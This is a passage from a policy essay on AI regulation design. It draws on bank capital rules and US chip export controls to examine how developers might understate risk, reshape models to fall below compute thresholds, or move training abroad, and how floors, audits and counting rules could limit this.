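Banking is a better test of a score law, because bank regulators have tried both coarse and fine scales. A bank's capital is, roughly, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The first Basel accord, of 1988, required banks to hold capital of at least 8% of their assets, with each asset's value first multiplied by a risk weight from a short list. Most loans to companies had a weight of 100%, whether the company was sound or nearly bankrupt.

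The second Basel accord, of 2004, let banks estimate each borrower's probability of default if their supervisors approved. A formula turned these estimates into risk weights. This approach is close to a pure risk score. Banks have far more data for it than AI developers do, because thousands of borrowers default every year.

The scores still varied between banks. In a 2013 study, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision had 32 large banks assess the same hypothetical loans. For a bank with a capital ratio of 10%, differences in method could move the reported ratio by as much as 2 percentage points either way, though the effect was less than 1 point for most banks. Two banks with the same loans and capital could therefore report ratios of 8% and 12%. But when the Committee examined banks' actual assets, it found that up to three-quarters of the variation in risk weights reflected real differences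 in what the banks owned. That would be fairly high reliability in the earlier worked example.

Bias was the more serious problem. German banks moved to the new system in stages, which let Behn, Haselmann and Vig compare individual loans under the old and new rules in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (a 2016 working paper, published in 2022). The banks' estimates of default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual rates. Loans under the new rules had lower risk weights than loans under the old rules but defaulted more often.

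The banks also charged higher interest on those loans, which suggests that they knew about the risk and left it out of the numbers they gave the regulator. Underreporting was worse at banks that had more to gain from it, which honest error wouldn't produce. The financial crisis doesn't easily explain why loans under the new system did worse than loans under the old one, though it may have raised defaults in general.

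Haldane and Madouros (2012) argued for much simpler rules in *The Dog and the Frisbee*, a Bank of England speech. They examined about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. The ratio of capital to total assets, with no risk weights, helped predict which banks would fail in the crisis, while the risk-weighted ratio did not.

This result shows only that coarse risk weights did worse than no weights in one crisis. People often cite it against fine scores, but banks had not yet adopted the second accord at the end of 2006, so their weights for loans still came mostly from the short list of 1988. A plain ratio also treats a safe government bond and a risky loan alike, which gives a bank that is short of capital a reason to prefer the risky loan.

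### Joining a score to a floor

The Basel Committee's 2017 reforms let banks keep using their own estimates but limited how much they can gain from them. Under the *output floor*, a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't be less than 72.5% of what they would be under regulators' standard weights. Suppose the standard weights give €100 billion and the bank's own estimates give €50 billion. The bank must use €72.5 billion, so its minimum capital at 8% is €5.8 billion instead of €4 billion. A separate capital minimum, 3% of total exposures with no risk weights, protects against mistakes in the standard weights.

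An AI law could do the same with a tier and a score. Suppose the tier requires 400 hours of outside testing a year, and the floor is 72.5% of that, or 290 hours. (The hours are invented.)

| Testing hours that the developer's risk estimate implies | Hours under the score alone | Hours under the score with a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 290 |
| 350 | 350 | 350 |
| 600 | 600 | 600 |

A developer that understates its model's risk can save at most 110 hours compared with the tier, and a developer with an unusually risky model still has more duties than the tier alone would give it. But a developer whose safeguards really have removed most of the risk also saves only 110 hours, so it has little reason to reduce risk further once it reaches the floor.

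The analogy with banking has limits. Supervisors can compare a bank's estimates with actual defaults within a few years, while an AI developer might underestimate the risk of a rare catastrophe for decades without anyone finding out. That makes a floor more important for AI, but also harder to set, because the tier's duties aren't based on loss data either. Testing also can't cover losses when an estimate is wrong, as a bank's capital can. A floor of 72.5% works only for duties that come in amounts, such as testing, monitoring or security spending, so it can't be applied to a ban.

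The floor could depend on who made the estimate. A regulator might set it at 90% of the tier's duties when the developer scores its own model, and at 60% when an independent team does so with full access to the evidence. It could lower the floor further for teams whose earlier predictions about smaller, more frequent harms, such as ordinary cybercrime, were accurate.

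## Keeping developers from reshaping models to fit the rules

Minimum duties limit what a developer can gain by understating its model's risk, but the developer can also change the model to qualify for lighter duties. This is often legal, since a law that starts at 10^26 FLOP of training compute lets anyone train with slightly less. How often developers are likely to do this depends on how sharply the duties rise.

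### The jump at the line

Suppose, with invented numbers, that crossing a compute threshold costs a developer $30 million in extra duties, and that each tenfold cut in training compute costs it $100 million because the model is weaker and sells less. Cutting compute by x orders of magnitude then costs $100 million × x, which is less than the duties if x is below 0.3, a factor of about 2. Developers would therefore shrink any model planned with up to about twice the threshold's compute. If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, a developer that planned to use 1.5 × 10^26 would lose about $18 million by getting below it, so it makes the cut. A developer that planned to use 3 × 10^26 would lose about $48 million, so it accepts the duties.

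Models then bunch just below the line, leaving a gap just above it. If crossing the line cost $10 million, developers would shrink only models up to 1.26 times the line, but at $100 million they would shrink models up to ten times the line. Under a ban, crossing costs the developer the model's whole profit. If that profit is $200 million, developers would shrink models up to a hundred times the line.

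Suppose a score replaces the jump, and the cost of duties rises smoothly by $30 million between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. If shrinking a model costs the same as before, no developer does it, because a tenfold cut in compute saves $30 million and costs $100 million. But the first small cuts are probably cheaper than later ones. If the cost is $100 million × x², where x is the cut in powers of ten, nearly every developer in the range uses about 29% less compute, since further cuts would cost more than they save. With the same costs under the tier, developers would shrink models up to 3.5 times the line and leave the rest unchanged.

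If planned models are spread evenly over powers of ten, the total reduction in orders of magnitude is the same under both designs, but the tier costs developers about 2.5 times as much because some of them make large cuts. But under the score, almost every developer adjusts a little, so the regulator has no short list of models to check.

### Real reductions and lower numbers

A developer who shrinks a model to fit the rules may be doing what lawmakers wanted, since a model trained with half the compute may be less capable and so less dangerous. The problem is changes that lower the measured quantity without reducing the danger. A developer might replace training compute with longer reasoning after release, tune a model to one particular test, or choose favourable assumptions for a risk estimate, as German banks apparently did with theirs.

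A regulator can often tell whether a developer has made a model less dangerous or only changed it to fit the rules by checking something the law doesn't measure. If a developer halves its training compute and the model also does worse on independent tests, the model has probably lost some ability. If the test results stay the same, the reduction in compute didn't make the model safer. The developer may have found a better training method and not been trying to avoid the rules, but the regulator mainly needs to know whether the danger fell.

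Some changes affect only how a model's compute is counted. Ball and Ramakrishnan list details that a compute law must specify, such as whether to include failed training runs and the compute used to generate artificial training data. They also cite estimates that post-training, the refinement of a model after its main training run, uses 10% to 20% of total compute. Leaving it out could lower the count by about 0.1 orders of magnitude. In the example with a constant cost of shrinking, a real cut of that size costs $10 million, while changing the count costs almost nothing.

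### Whether AI models bunch below the thresholds

No published study appears to show models bunching just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan warned in 2025 that developers might keep models just under a threshold, but gave no data. They noted that OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP, though it could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. This shows that the threshold can miss capable models, but it isn't evidence that developers reshape models to stay below it, because they would make small models anyway to reduce running costs.

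Bunching could be happening despite the lack of evidence. If each tenfold range of compute normally had ten models, about three would be in the twofold range above the line, and chance alone would leave that range empty about 5% of the time. Outsiders also have to estimate the compute of many models, and a twofold error would blur a cluster this narrow.

There are also reasons to expect little bunching so far. California's law took effect only in January 2026, and its duties may cost much less than $30 million. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model for the stricter tier even if it falls below the line.

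### Nvidia's chips for China

The best-documented parallel comes from US export controls on computer chips. The rule of 7 October 2022 restricted chips that met two conditions, according to the analyst newsletter SemiAnalysis. A chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and have a processing score of at least 4,800. (The score is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits.)

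A month later, Nvidia confirmed that it was offering a new chip, the A800, in China. Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) called it the first reported attempt by an American company to make advanced processors for China under the new rules. Fortune (2023) reported that the A800 and its successor, the H800, had data transfer rates below the 600-gigabyte threshold. SemiAnalysis claims that hundreds of thousands of these chips reached China, and that they performed almost identically to the restricted A100 and H100 in real AI work.

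The government revised the rule on 17 October 2023. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the new version dropped the transfer rate, the number Nvidia had designed its chips for China around. A data-centre chip now needed a regular licence if its score was at least 4,800, or if its score was at least 1,600 and its performance density was at least 5.92. Performance density is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, and it separates efficient modern chips from old ones. The changes were due to take effect on 17 November, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that they applied immediately to its strongest data-centre products, including the A800 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023).

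Nvidia also developed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the Biden administration's rules, as Fortune (2025) reported. On 9 April 2025, the Trump administration told the company that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. For that quarter, NVIDIA (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion and a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. The government also turned the H20's specifications into a new limit by requiring a licence for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs as US gov't chokes off*.

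The 2022 rule was easy to design around because it covered a chip only if the chip met both conditions, so Nvidia needed to reduce only the quantity that mattered less to buyers. The strictest tier in California's AI law also requires two conditions, high compute and high revenue. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends separate thresholds for compute and cost, either of which would trigger duties. A developer can trade one for the other, for example by replacing human-written training data with machine-generated data, which takes a lot of compute but little money.

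Nvidia also responded faster than the regulator, offering a new chip within about a month, while the government took a year to revise the rule and another 18 months to restrict the H20. A year was quick by government standards, according to Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023).

Closing gaps can create other problems. One commenter on the 2022 rule complained that only a few specialists could fully understand it. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security disagreed but simplified some of the calculations. It also defended acting quickly, arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. Similarly, if an AI regulator announced a lower compute threshold well in advance, developers could rush to finish training runs before it applied.

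Nvidia had billions of dollars in sales at stake, far more than an AI developer would save by avoiding a requirement to publish reports. The case is therefore a better guide to what would happen under a prohibited band than under a disclosure law.

### When two failing models pass together

Some rules let a developer pass by combining models that would each fail. Suppose a law requires a model to succeed at fewer than half the tasks on a biology test and fewer than half on a cyber test. (The scores are invented.)

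| Service | Biology tasks solved | Cyber tasks solved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 10% | Fails |
| Model B | 10% | 80% | Fails |
| Random choice of A or B for each request | 45% | 45% | Passes |

The combined service passes although the developer has made neither model safer. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) works out when a regulator can prevent this. In the paper's setup, the regulator sees only a service's test results, which vary by chance. Each provider pays an entry fee and receives a licence whose value depends on those results. Ideally, every non-compliant provider expects a loss and stays out, while every compliant provider expects a profit.

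Such a scheme exists only if any random mixture of non-compliant services is also non-compliant and the set of non-compliant services includes its own boundary. Mathematicians call such a set a credal set. Rules with several separate pass marks usually break the mixture condition, as in the table.

The regulator could reject every service whose results look like a mixture of failing models, but it would then also reject an honest developer's single model that solves 45% of the tasks on each test. Alternatively, it could require the average of the two scores to be below 40%. Models A and B and their mixture all average 45%, so all three would fail. But a model could still pass with 70% on biology and 5% on cyber, because the low score offsets the high one.

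This slightly favours a risk score over a list of capability thresholds. An estimate of total expected harm meets the condition if it weights each harm by how often the model succeeds at the corresponding dangerous task, because the estimate for a mixture is then the average of the estimates for its parts.

Singh and colleagues tested the idea on small problems, not frontier models. In one experiment, two image classifiers had to tell land birds from water birds, and the non-compliant one often relied on the background. The compliant classifier's licence reached the maximum value of 250, while the other never earned back its entry fee of 15. The theorem also assumes that the regulator can't look inside the service. A regulator with the right to test models A and B separately could reject both.

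### How much auditing is enough

Audits deter a developer from misreporting if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss when caught is at least as large as the gain from cheating. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) derives this condition for settings such as lending and university admissions, where applicants can improve or fake their records.

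If a developer could save $30 million by underreporting its compute, and random audits would catch it 10% of the time, it would have to lose $300 million when caught to be deterred, including the $30 million it would then have to spend on meeting its duties. With a 50% chance of detection, $60 million would be enough. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would be far too small by itself, though a developer caught lying might have committed several violations and might also lose customers.

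In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, auditing more than is needed to deter cheating does harm. If a 10% detection rate already deters everyone, raising it to 20% prevents no further cheating but doubles the number of honest developers whom auditors wrongly accuse. Heavier penalties can replace frequent audits as a deterrent, but they also fall on the wrongly accused. In the model, an organisation that doesn't bear this harm prefers rare checks and severe penalties, while a planner who counts it prefers more checks and milder penalties.

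A uniform audit rate may still leave some cheating, because a startup with few assets has less to lose than a large company. Deterring the rest might cost more than it is worth. A developer that can lower its duties by misreporting either its compute or its test results will stop only if the regulator audits both well enough.

Audits can let a regulator safely use measures that are informative but easy to fake, which it might otherwise have to drop. But they do nothing to stop lawful redesigns such as the A800, in which an auditor would have found nothing wrong.

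### Distilled and modified models

A law that regulates only the last company to work on a model can make the model less safe. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study a general developer that builds a model and a specialist that adapts it. Both contribute to the model's safety, and they share the revenue, which rises with safety. Each bears a cost equal to the square of its contribution.

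In one of the paper's examples, the general developer and the specialist share revenue equally, and without regulation each contributes 0.25 to safety, for a total of 0.5. If the law requires a final level of at least 0.49 but only the specialist has to meet it, the general developer can contribute nothing, because the specialist will meet the requirement alone to stay in business. Safety then falls to 0.49, all of it contributed by the specialist. By the same formulas, a minimum of 0.38 would lower safety to 0.38, while a minimum below 0.375 would have no effect.

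Safety floors on both companies can work much better. If the general developer has to reach 0.5 and the specialist has to raise the total to 1, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they would without regulation. An informal agreement couldn't achieve this, because each company would gain by cutting its own contribution. The analysis leaves out competition and liability and reduces safety to one number, but it gives a reason to keep duties on the original developer when another company modifies its model.

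Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new one, and takes on a provider's duties, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. This spares thousands of businesses that make small adjustments from those duties. But if the original took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a company could add almost 3 × 10^25, nearly three times the threshold for systemic risk, without becoming a provider. Casper and colleagues also note that even modest further development can substantially alter a highly capable model.

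Distilled models raise a similar problem. Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and then uses its outputs to train a student with 10^25 FLOP. The student may inherit much of the teacher's ability, but the compute used to train it is far below the American threshold. Because New York dropped its provision on distilled models, whether a student is covered there depends on how its developer must count compute.

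Casper and colleagues would count the teacher's training, which brings this student's total to 2.1 × 10^26. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs below $6 million, excluding the cost of the more powerful model that helped train it. But a weak model for mobile phones would also exceed the line if it had learned from a large enough teacher. To avoid this, the regulator could presume that a student has its teacher's dangerous abilities unless the developer shows otherwise with tests.

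They would also count discarded experiments, which guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, leave out. For example, a project with a final training run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP and 3 × 10^25 of abandoned attempts would be above 10^26 under one method and below it under the other. Their other counting rules include:

- exempting open models and data that other organisations published, but possibly counting the developer's own open releases from the previous six months, so that it can't publish a half-finished model and then start its count from zero
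- exempting work done only to reduce risks to society, such as testing for national security dangers
- requiring an itemised report that auditors can check

US chip controls count several weak chips on one circuit board together, so a manufacturer can't avoid the limit by dividing the processing among them. An AI law could likewise test models together if a developer offers them as one system.

### Smaller steps and buffers

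Counting rules make it harder for developers to get under a threshold without really changing the model, and smaller steps reduce what they gain by getting under it. In the example where each unit of shrinking costs the same, a regulator could replace the single $30 million jump with three well-separated jumps of $10 million. If planned models were spread evenly across sizes, developers would shrink the same number of models, but by only a third as much on average.

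A buffer below the main line also lets the regulator see the models that developers most likely reshaped to stay under it, which in the original example all end up just under 10^26 FLOP. If developers had to report every model above 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the regulator could test a random sample to find out whether those models were less dangerous than the ones above the main line. The 2023 chip rule has a similar buffer, in which weaker data-centre chips need only an expedited licence for China. The buffer's lower edge creates another jump in duties, so the duties inside the buffer should be light.

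### Regulating the company instead of the model

A company gains little by reshaping one model if the law covers companies rather than individual models. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, a developer above the spending threshold might have to report regularly on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in its models, and report major decisions in between. The law would not need to define when a modified model becomes a new one. Because the developer would already be covered, it would also have no reason to avoid looking for dangerous abilities, as it might if finding one brought it under the law.

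A company could try to stay under a spending threshold by dividing its spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, for example through the common-control tests in banking law. They also expect such attempts to be obvious, because so few companies work at the frontier. A spending threshold still creates a jump in obligations, but a company would have to cut or reclassify research across the whole business to avoid it.

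The more serious objection is that the law would miss dangerous models from smaller developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread far beyond the leading companies. They suggest a separate company-based regime if there are few such developers, and large investments in protecting critical infrastructure if there are many.

They also describe a hybrid, in which training a single model with more than 10^26 FLOP brings the whole company under the law. After that, the company can't escape by shrinking or distilling its next model. But training its first model above the threshold would bring more new duties, because the law would also cover everything else the company does. The hybrid would therefore give a developer with many smaller products a stronger reason to stop just below 10^26 FLOP.

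## Allowing for developers who move or withdraw

Rules on the whole company give a developer less reason to reshape a single model, but the developer can still leave. There are several ways to do so, and each escapes a different kind of rule. The developer can train a model abroad or run it for customers from foreign data centres. It can withdraw a product from a market or never launch it there. It can also move the company's legal seat.

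| Move | Rule it escapes | Example of a rule that still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Training abroad | A ban on training inside the country | A testing duty for models on sale in the country |
| Hosting abroad | A duty on the country's data centres | A testing duty for models on sale in the country |
| Withdrawing the product | A testing duty for models on sale in the country | A ban on training inside the country |
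| Moving the company's seat | A reporting duty for companies based in the country | A testing duty for models on sale in the country |

Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the EU's AI Act may cover models that companies never release publicly. A developer that stopped selling a model in the EU might therefore still have duties if it used the model in-house.

Training abroad is probably the easiest way for a developer to avoid a country's rules, because customers don't notice where a model was trained and the World Bank calls computing power "highly tradable across borders", whereas withdrawing a product means giving up its sales. Developers are therefore likely to find a country's ban on training easier to avoid than a ban on sales. But a ban on sales prevents less harm, since the model still exists and people abroad can use it to attack the country that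 banned it.

### How much leakage a ban can withstand

Suppose a country bans a group of models with an expected harm of $30 billion and an expected benefit of $10 billion. These numbers are invented, but close to those in the earlier example with tenfold error. If none of the risk moves abroad, the ban is worth $20 billion.

If a share L of the risk reappears abroad, where it threatens the country as much as before, the ban prevents only $30 billion × (1 − L) of harm, but the country still loses the whole $10 billion benefit. The ban's net value is then $20 billion − $30 billion × L, which falls to zero when two thirds of the risk moves abroad. If relocated models are 1.5 times as harmful, perhaps because their new host country requires no safeguards, the ban breaks even when only 44% of the risk moves, and above that share the country would be better off with no law.

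An alternative to the ban is a duty that would halve the risk, cost $1 billion and drive out 5% of the models. It would prevent $14.25 billion of harm from the models that stay. After subtracting the $1 billion cost and the $0.5 billion of benefit the country loses from the models that leave, the duty is worth $12.75 billion. The ban is worth more only if its leakage is below about 24%.

| Change to the example | Ban is worse than no law if leakage is above | Value of the duty | Ban beats the duty if leakage is below |
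|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | $12.75 billion | 24% |
| Relocated models are 1.5 times as harmful | 44% | $12 billion | 18% |
| Relocated models are half as harmful | Never | $13.5 billion | 43% |
| The duty cuts risk by only a quarter | 67% | $5.6 billion | 48% |
| The duty drives out 20% of models | 67% | $9 billion | 37% |
| Expected harm is only $15 billion | 33% | $5.6 billion | Never |
| People at home can still use relocated models | Never | $13.25 billion | 34% |

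In the last row, the benefits return along with the risk. The ban then can't be worse than no law, because the models it actually stops would do more harm than good. But the duty is still better than the ban if more than about a third of the risk returns.

Leakage can happen even if no developer moves. If a ban leads criminals to use a foreign rival's model instead of the banned one, the harm they do with it counts as leakage. Harm from people who would have used the rival's model anyway doesn't count, because the ban didn't cause it. Leakage is therefore hard to measure, since a regulator has to estimate what people would have done without the rule.

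### How a score changes who leaves

The increase in duties at a tier's threshold matters most when a developer decides whether to shrink a model. When deciding whether to leave, the developer compares the total cost of its duties with the cost of leaving, including lost sales.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three developers have models with risks of 1, 2 and 6 in 1,000. A law with tiers costs each developer $30 million, while a law with risk scores costs each one $10 million for every 1 in 1,000 of risk. The average cost is $30 million under both laws.

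| Model's risk | Cost under the tier | Cost under the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $30 million | $10 million |
| 2 in 1,000 | $30 million | $20 million |
| 6 in 1,000 | $30 million | $60 million |

If leaving costs $50 million, all three developers stay with the tier, but with the score the riskiest one leaves and takes two thirds of the total risk with it. If leaving costs $25 million, all three leave with the tier, but only the riskiest leaves with the score. The developers who leave because of a score therefore tend to be the dangerous ones, so a regulator that only counted departures would underestimate the leakage.

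But a score also gives the riskiest developer another way to save money. If it could halve its model's risk with a $15 million safeguard, its total cost would fall to $45 million. Leaving costs $50 million, so it would stay. The tier gives it no reason to buy the safeguard. Capping the duty at $45 million would also keep this developer, which is another argument for capping a score.

Measurement error makes a score less attractive when developers can leave. If testers mistakenly give the middle developer's model a risk of 6 in 1,000, that developer may also leave, and the country would then lose a fairly safe model.

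### Chinese developers and rented chips

The best evidence that developers will train abroad comes from US chip controls, not from a safety law. The controls stopped Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's most advanced chips, but for several years they could apparently rent the same chips legally in other countries.

People with direct knowledge told the Financial Times that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, according to Jacobs in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*. The shift began after Washington restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025. DeepSeek kept training in China because it had built up a large stock of chips before the latest bans.

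ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia through the company Aolani Cloud, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, which relies on a Wall Street Journal report. The hardware would probably cost more than $2.5 billion. Nvidia's spokesman said the export rules allowed such arrangements "by design".

Moving a training run can also be physically easy. Mondaq's *Post-Recission* describes a report that engineers from one Chinese company carried 80 terabytes of data to Malaysia, where they used American chips to develop models they planned to take home.

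The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. These figures are shares of China's total capacity, including chips made in China, so they can't be used as leakage rates. Leakage is the share of the computing power cut off by the controls that Chinese companies rent back. If the controls had cut off 100 units and the companies had rented back 25, leakage would be 25%. Nobody knows how much computing power China would have had without the controls, so the actual rate can't be calculated from the institute's estimate.

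Some chips also cross the border illegally. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling.

These companies moved their training to get much better chips, which are worth far more to them than the savings from avoiding a safety report. The case shows that companies can move training quickly when they have a lot to gain or lose. It is better evidence of how developers would respond to a ban on training than to a modest duty.

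### From tiers of countries to tracing the customer

The US government has tried two designs for limiting this kind of leakage. The first, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, put countries into three tiers. According to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*, the United States and 18 close allies faced few restrictions on advanced AI chips, while the bottom tier could not import them at all. In the middle tier, a customer could import up to about 1,700 H100 chips without a licence. Larger orders counted towards a limit of 50,000 chips per country, which a government could double by reaching an agreement with Washington.

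The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes a finer scheme within the middle tier, under which a data-centre company could apply for approval as a "validated end user". If approved, it got an allowance separate from its country's. The requirements covered ownership, cybersecurity, staff and supply chains, so a trustworthy company could partly escape the consequences of being in a less trusted country.

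In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, BIS told its staff not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The Commerce Department later called the rule "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". Nobody enforced the tiers, so there is no evidence of how much leakage they would have prevented.

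The replacement, which took effect on 19 November 2026, is based on who uses the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know that a foreign data centre will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies based in China, Macau or other listed countries. TPP is the processing score from the earlier chip rules, added up over all the chips. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those places, so a Chinese developer can't avoid it by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore.

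| | AI Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Main way of sorting | Three tiers of countries | Location of the customer's headquarters or ultimate parent |
| Amount allowed without a licence | 26.9 million TPP per customer per year in the middle tier | Access to 12 million TPP per data centre or linked group |
| Equivalent in H100 chips | About 1,700 | About 757 |
| Control on exporting model weights | Yes, for some advanced closed models | No |

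ByteDance's planned 36,000 chips would be more than 100 times the new threshold. Under the earlier assumptions (10^15 operations per second and chips busy 40% of the time), a cluster just below the threshold would take a little over a year to reach the EU's line of 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach the American line of 10^26. The threshold therefore seems low enough to prevent most frontier training, although smaller clusters can still run finished models.

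The rule counts linked data centres together, even if the link is only digital. A developer can't easily avoid the rule by splitting one training run among several sites, because the sites would have to be linked. It could more easily avoid the rule when answering customers' questions, by renting small amounts of computing power from separate data centres, since each can work alone.

Some country tiers remain. The new rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government thinks chips are likely to be diverted. US-owned recipients are exempt if the parties file monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement, with an exception for approved companies.

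BIS also announced that a 2023 rule had always covered some rentals. In its reading, exporters already needed a licence if a restricted company was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of its computing power. It advised companies that had read the rule more narrowly to report themselves. This may deter companies from relying on loopholes, but it also makes it harder for honest companies to plan.

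Exporters don't need a licence for chips that stay in the United States, so the rule's text still doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents computing power from an American data centre, as National Law Review (2026) points out in another article.

Companies responded to these controls much as developers have responded to other regulatory cutoffs. Before the rule came out, Chinese companies were already trying to reserve capacity abroad, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* describes talks about leasing at least 8,000 chips in Europe, where the new country licences wouldn't apply. Nvidia had reportedly told data centres to limit Chinese customers to 49% of capacity, just below BIS's 50% cutoff. The worldwide limit would still cover an 8,000-chip lease,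 which shows the advantage of tracing customers over listing countries.

### What developers withhold from Europe

Developers have also kept products out of the EU. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, studied 375 language models released between June 2018 and May 2026. tportal's *Zašto Europa kaska za SAD-om?* reports that companies delayed or withheld at least 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the United States. Regulation was the main cause in 56 of 68 cases.

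Most of the trouble came from data protection law, and the researchers expect any effect of the AI Act to appear only in later years. The EU and the UK have similar data protection laws, so the researchers attribute the difference between them to stricter enforcement and slower guidance in the EU. This suggests that an AI regulator could prevent some withdrawals by giving developers clear and prompt answers, without weakening their duties.

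The 11% isn't a leakage rate either, because it includes models that arrived late, such as the Claude 3 Opus web app, which reached the EU after 71 days. It also counts all releases equally, whether or not they are dangerous. And when a developer withholds a model from the EU, people elsewhere can still use it, so the risk that crosses borders may not fall.

Apple made a similar decision in June 2026. It announced that its new assistant, Siri AI, would come to Macs and watches in the EU but not, for now, to iPhones or iPads. Business Standard's *Regulators refusing to engage* quotes Apple as blaming the Commission's interpretation of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. A company can thus withdraw only the part of a product that a rule makes expensive, which costs it much less than leaving the market.

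Some European developers may be moving their training too. Bertin Martens of the Brussels think tank Bruegel says leading startups have kept their headquarters in Europe but train in the United States, according to *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準*, a report by Taiwan's udn. He blames Europe's shortage of computing power and uncertainty about its rules. Training abroad doesn't free the startups from the AI Act if they sell their models in the EU, so the shortage may matter more than he suggests.

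Threats to leave are weaker evidence than any of these cases. OpenAI's chief executive said in 2023 that the company might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the planned AI law, but it stayed.

| Case | What happened | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in the EU, 2023 | Threat, not carried out | Draft AI Act |
| Moonshot in Europe, 2026 | Reported talks | US chip controls |
| Alibaba and ByteDance in Southeast Asia | Reported move of training | US chip controls |
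| European startups in the United States | Move of training, described by one researcher | Lack of computing power and legal uncertainty |
| Siri AI on EU iPhones and iPads | Announced withdrawal | Digital Markets Act |

None of these companies moved its headquarters. Regulators should expect a company to move a training run elsewhere or withhold a product feature long before it leaves altogether.

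### When a foreign rival fills the gap

Customers can also replace a restricted model with a foreign one. US models' share of downloads from platforms such as Hugging Face fell from 60% to 16% in four years, according to The Wire China's *Surrounding American AI from the South* (2026). The main reason was cheap Chinese models rather than American regulation, but customers who lose access to an American model now have more alternatives.

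The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is a weak example of one developer stepping in when another's model is withdrawn. Fast Company's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* notes that Moonshot released Kimi K3 a few weeks later and then published its weights. But the suspension can't have been the reason Moonshot built the model, since it lasted only 18 days and large training runs take longer to plan and carry out. Kimi K3 also didn't fill the gap directly, because it came out in July, after Anthropic had restored access.

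Even so, a longer suspension would probably have sent some customers to Kimi K3, whose published weights the US government couldn't have recalled. A regulator considering banning a model should therefore ask how soon a comparable open-weight model will appear. If one will appear in three months, most of the ban's benefit has to come from what defenders can do in that time.

### Whether regulation drives developers away

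In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe a contest in which governments use AI, privacy and copyright law to promote their own interests, while companies try to influence the rules. If countries' rules differ, companies can look for the lightest ones. If every country also enforces its own rules strictly, companies face a fragmented market. They expect some countries with similar interests to form clubs with common rules, but doubt that harmonisation will go very far.

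Research on taxes supports part of this account. *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva, 2016) found that when a country let the most successful inventors keep 1% more of their income, the number of foreign ones living there rose by about 1%, but the number of domestic ones rose by only about 0.03%. If AI companies behave similarly, which is far from certain, a strict law would discourage foreign developers much more than it would drive out domestic ones.

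Sceptics think politicians exaggerate the danger. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that dropping safety rules doesn't give a country a lasting lead, because AI abilities spread too quickly. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He also argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that investment flows towards regulated markets. But much of the research he cites on regulation and innovation concerns environmental law, and factories are harder to move than training runs.

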